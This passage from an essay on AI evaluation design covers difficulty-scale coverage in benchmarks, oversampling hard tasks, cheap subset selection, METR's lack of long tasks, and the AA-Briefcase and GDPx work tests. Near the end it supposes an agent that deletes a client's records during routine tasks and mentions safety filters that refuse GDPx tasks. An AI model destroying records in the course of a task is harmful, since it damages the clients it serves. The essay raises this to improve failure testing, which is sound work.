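where the lead is one model's score minus another's, and L is the most that the lead can change per unit of difficulty. Suppose a model's lead rises evenly from zero on the easiest questions to 30 points on the hardest, so L is 0.3 and the lead averages 15 points if all difficulties count equally. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, has a mismatch of 0.164. The lead measured on it could be wrong by up to 4.9 points, which is too little to reverse the order of the two models.

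Sun and colleagues use a uniform target, in which every part of the scale counts equally. They prove that this is the safest choice for a tester who knows nothing about where on the scale two models differ. With any other weights, the difference could lie mostly where the weights are low, and the benchmark would understate it. They do not claim that the uniform target is always best, and it usually isn't for tests of real work, because work is not spread evenly over difficulty. The population in the worked example has 700 routine, 250 moderate and 50 hard tasks. If each group is spread over a third of the scale, a perfectly representative sample would have a mismatch of about 0.22 with the uniform target, a larger mismatch than any of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues measured.

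The second measure is the largest gap in difficulty between neighbouring questions. If a model improves only on difficulties inside that gap, its chance of solving each benchmark question stays the same, so no number of repeated runs can reveal the improvement. If the improvement covers a stretch wider than the largest gap, at least one question must fall within it, and enough repeated runs will detect it.

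This is a worst case, and it is inconsistent with the one-parameter item response model that Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty. In that model, a rise in ability improves an AI model's chances on every question, so an improvement cannot be confined to a gap. Questions at the edges of the gap would still register the improvement, but less well. If an AI model's ability is in the middle of a gap four units wide, the nearest questions are two units away, and each gives 42% as much information as a question at the AI model's own level. Real improvements are probably somewhere between the two cases, since training on one kind of problem often helps with related kinds.

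Sun and colleagues placed the questions on the scale by running 12 language models on most of the benchmarks, with up to 32 attempts per question. For agent benchmarks, they used published results from 15 to 66 models. Of the 25 benchmarks, 10 have a mismatch of at least 0.10 and 8 have a largest gap of at least 0.10. Only HumanEval, a programming test, has both. The last column of the table below is calculated and gives the largest gap to expect if the same number of questions fell at random along the scale.

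| Benchmark | Questions | Mismatch | Largest gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.03 |
| BBH-5 objects (logic puzzles) | 250 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.02 |
| AMC23 (school mathematics competition) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.10 |
| AIME24 (school mathematics competition) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.13 |
| AIME26 (school mathematics competition) | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.13 |
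| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.10 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.002 |

The gaps in AIME26 and CORE-Bench Hard are about what chance would produce in such short tests, so adding more questions of the same kind would shrink them. HumanEval and the logic puzzles have gaps about five times as large as chance would produce, because their questions cluster.

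Both measures describe only the questions on the scale, which usually runs from a benchmark's easiest question to its hardest. On such a scale, a test of only easy tasks could have no mismatch and no large gap, so these measures can't show that a test lacks hard tasks.

### Filling a gap with rewritten questions

Sun and colleagues also built BenchFill, a program that writes questions to fill gaps in the difficulty scale. It finds the largest gap and has a language model rewrite existing questions so that their difficulty falls in the middle of it. The calibration models then attempt each new question, which places it on the scale, and the best candidates become examples for the next round. A second language model checks the answers, and human experts review the final choices.

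Adding three new questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the sum of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Three perfectly placed questions would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18%. A fresh set of runs would probably show a slightly larger average error than the reported 0.005, because BenchFill keeps the candidate whose estimated difficulty is closest to the target, and part of that closeness comes from lucky estimates.

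BenchFill's method suits competition mathematics, where a rewritten problem is still a competition problem. A rewritten legal task, however, might have the right difficulty without resembling anything a lawyer does. BenchFill also adds questions without accounting for how often people encounter such problems, so a score on the filled benchmark is no closer to measuring the share of real work a model can do.

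### Drawing more hard tasks and weighting them back

Survey statisticians *oversample* small groups, drawing more people from them than their share of the population and then giving those answers less weight. The same method works for hard tasks. In the worked example, the model's success rates were 90%, 60% and 10% on routine, moderate and hard tasks. The table gives standard errors for three ways of drawing about 100 tasks from a much larger population with the same mix.

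| Tasks drawn (routine, moderate, hard) | Standard error of the overall rate | Standard error on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random (about 70, 25, 5) | 4.1 points | 13 points |
| 33, 33, 33 | 4.2 points | 5.2 points |
| 50, 30, 20 | 3.7 points | 6.7 points |

With 33 tasks from each group, the plain average would be 53%. Weighting the groups by their true shares gives the correct 78.5%. The standard error of this weighted average is almost the same as for a random sample, and the standard error on hard tasks is less than half as large. The 50, 30, 20 split has smaller standard errors than the random sample both overall and on hard tasks, because fixing the group sizes removes the chance variation in the mix.

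A tester who wants only the overall rate has little reason to oversample hard tasks. They are 5% of the population, so even a 13-point error on them moves the overall rate by less than a point. Oversampling is useful when the tester also wants to know how performance varies across kinds of tasks.

The tester has to sort the tasks into groups before the models attempt them, for example by human completion time, expert ratings or the results of older models. Wrong labels make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the tester knows how many tasks carry each label and draws at random within each. The loss of precision can still be large. Each of the 33 routine tasks accounts for about 2% of the overall score, so a hard task mislabelled as routine lowers the score by about two points if the model fails it.

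A language model can help sort tasks by difficulty. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, November 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing a subset of tasks from ten agent benchmarks. One method uses a judge model to rate the difficulty of each task from its description, before any agent has tried it. When 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were selected, agents failed 53.0% of those chosen by the judge, compared with 27.4% of those chosen at random.

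The judge's selection is useful to a developer who wants to find faults, but a reader who took 53% as the failure rate for the whole benchmark would nearly double the true figure. If agents fail 27.4% of all 500 tasks, they fail 137 tasks, of which 53 are among the judge's 100 and 84 are among the other 400, a failure rate of 21% for the second group. A tester could draw some tasks at random from each group and weight the two failure rates by the groups' shares of the benchmark, 20% and 80%. This would give an unbiased overall rate and still provide plenty of failures to study.

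### Mid-difficulty tasks against random subsets

Ndzomga estimates that evaluating one agent on the selected benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, costs a median of about $800 in model fees. To reduce this cost, he proposes running new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time, which are the most informative. The study used results from eight agent benchmarks and 33 *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and controls its steps.

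This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and ranked agents more reliably than random subsets of the same size, which varied a lot in quality. The rankings held up even when agents used a scaffold that was not used to choose the tasks. With the best selection method, about nine in ten pairs of agents kept the order they had on the full benchmark.

Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable than predictions of their ranks. The best method explained 90% of the variation in scores when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, but 65% when he left out a whole scaffold. The greater difficulty of predicting scores for new models helps to explain why Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found no reliable advantage for informative subsets.

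The middle band also has to be updated as agents improve. If their ability rises by two units, they go from solving a task half the time to solving it 88% of the time, and the task gives only 42% as much information as before. A developer who kept using last year's middle band would soon have a test of easy tasks. Ndzomga recommends occasional full runs to detect such changes. The method also needs enough tasks in the band. SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four, so Ndzomga left it out of the main results.

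The best methods for estimating the overall success rate in Asgari and colleagues' study imitate representative sampling. *Category partition* sorts tasks by features such as repository, error messages and length, then takes one task from each category in turn. It had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. For GPT-5.2 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, it cut the cost of SWE-bench Verified from $225 to $47, and its estimate was within 0.8 points of the true success rate. This single result is weak evidence, since a random sample of 100 tasks would come as close about one time in six. Category partition also takes the longest tasks in each category first, so it lacks the guarantee of a random draw, and its errors could be larger for an agent that handles long tasks differently.

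### METR's missing long tasks

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take eight hours and the curve's slope is 1. Under METR's formula, models with horizons of 16, 32 and 64 hours would succeed on those tasks 67%, 80% and 89% of the time. With only ten such tasks, the standard error of each rate is about 10 to 15 points, so the evaluation could easily miss a fourfold difference in horizon. The estimated horizon then depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

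Random sampling would not have prevented this. A sample that counts every task equally will nearly always miss work as long as GDPval's 605-hour task. A tester could oversample by duration and weight by hours, but long tasks take a lot of work to prepare. Timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a working week, and METR usually wants several successful attempts. The longer tasks reported for METR's November 2026 suite should raise the limit.

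### Two work tests designed to be hard

Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase to test agents on long, messy office projects. According to *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, June 2026), experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months writing 91 tasks in four projects: data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. The projects come with nearly 2,000 files, including exports with more than 25,000 Slack messages, and some files contradict one another.

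The launch article describes no step that removed tasks because models could solve them. The tasks are hard because the agent has to find facts that the writers scattered over many files. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those needing five or more files. The design imitates office work reasonably well, but nobody drew the four projects from a list of real ones, so the share of office work that is this complicated is unknown.

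Claude Fable 5, the best model at launch, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. Such a strict rule produces low scores even for fairly good work. If each task had 20 independent checks and a model passed each check 85% of the time, it would pass all 20 on only 4% of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard of December 2026 ranks models by a combined rating, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 1811 and Claude Opus 5.5 second at 1796. Like GDPval-AA's, this rating only compares models with one another.

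SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx in November 2026. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject sampling tasks by share of GDP or from O\*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models pay for themselves, and think a test of progress should concentrate on those. They chose 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law, finance and software engineering, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The *GDPx* website lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies.

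Expected AI revenue is a legitimate target, just as wages are. But according to the business site Under30CEO, the score weights each field equally, so alignment research counts as much as software engineering. Weights based on expected revenue would fit that target much better, although revenue forecasts would be uncertain.

Kan and colleagues also set the difficulty of their tasks relative to current models. They say they wanted tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, and needed experts to make sure that the tasks were "hard for the right reasons". Selecting tasks this way is close to adversarial filtering. In a later post, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call the tasks "truly representative of their respective domains". Tasks chosen so that models fail most of them can be realistic, but they can be representative only if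 models also fail most of the work in those fields.

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. Kan and colleagues argue that low starting scores leave room to tell future models apart, and the rise within a month supports this. The test is worse at separating models with similar scores. With 206 tasks and three attempts at each, a score near 18% has a standard error of 1.5 to 2.7 points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks, depending on how consistent the attempts are. The difference between Gemini 4 Carbon (10.9%) and Gemini 4 Neon (10.1%) could easily be due to chance.

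### Maximum ability and worst failures

A representative sample is a poor way to find out what a system can do at its best. In the population of 1,000 tasks, a model whose success rate on hard tasks rose from 10% to 50% would gain only two percentage points overall, less than the standard error of a 100-task sample. Yet that change could decide whether an engineering firm can give the model its most difficult designs, or whether the model can carry out a serious cyberattack. To answer these questions, the tester needs many tasks near the limit of the system's ability, and one verified success is enough to prove that the system can do a task.

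A random sample can also miss the worst failures. An agent that deletes a client's records once in a thousand tasks would probably not do so in a random test of 100. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take 3,000 random tasks, which would cost about $93,000 at the $31 per task that Fable 5 cost on AA-Briefcase. A targeted search is much cheaper if the tester has some idea where to look. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 failed 91.7% of the tasks that the judge model selected and 64.5% of those drawn at random.

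Hard tests can miss the worst failures, though. METR has found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and an agent may be more likely to delete records during a routine clean-up than while designing a chip. Evaluators looking for dangerous failures should therefore choose tasks, including easy ones, by how much damage a mistake could do.

Measuring maximum ability also requires removing anything that holds the system back. On GDPx, some models' safety filters block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and a blocked task counts as a failure. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without these three fields. They consider both rankings defensible, because the filters limit what a customer can use a model for. But only a ranking without refusals comes close to measuring what the model can do.

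A model's score on a test of selected hard tasks does not measure the share of work it can do. Under30CEO reported that the top performer on GDPx, which scored 12%, "clears only 12% of the work", and advised company founders to keep people reviewing accounting and contract work. Human review may well be wise, but the score is weak evidence for it. Suppose tasks like those in GDPx take up 2% of the working time in finance, and a model can do none of those tasks and 80% of the rest (both figures are invented). It could then do 78.4% of the work.

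The zeros in finance and law are also weak evidence about how a model's abilities differ between fields. Different companies wrote the tasks for each field, and nothing shows that the tasks are equally hard. The zero on GDPx and the 50% success rate on the MIT survey's text-only legal tasks can both be right, because the two sets of tasks cover different parts of a lawyer's work. SemiAnalysis could make its scores easier to interpret by having people in each field record how much of their time they spend on work like its tasks.
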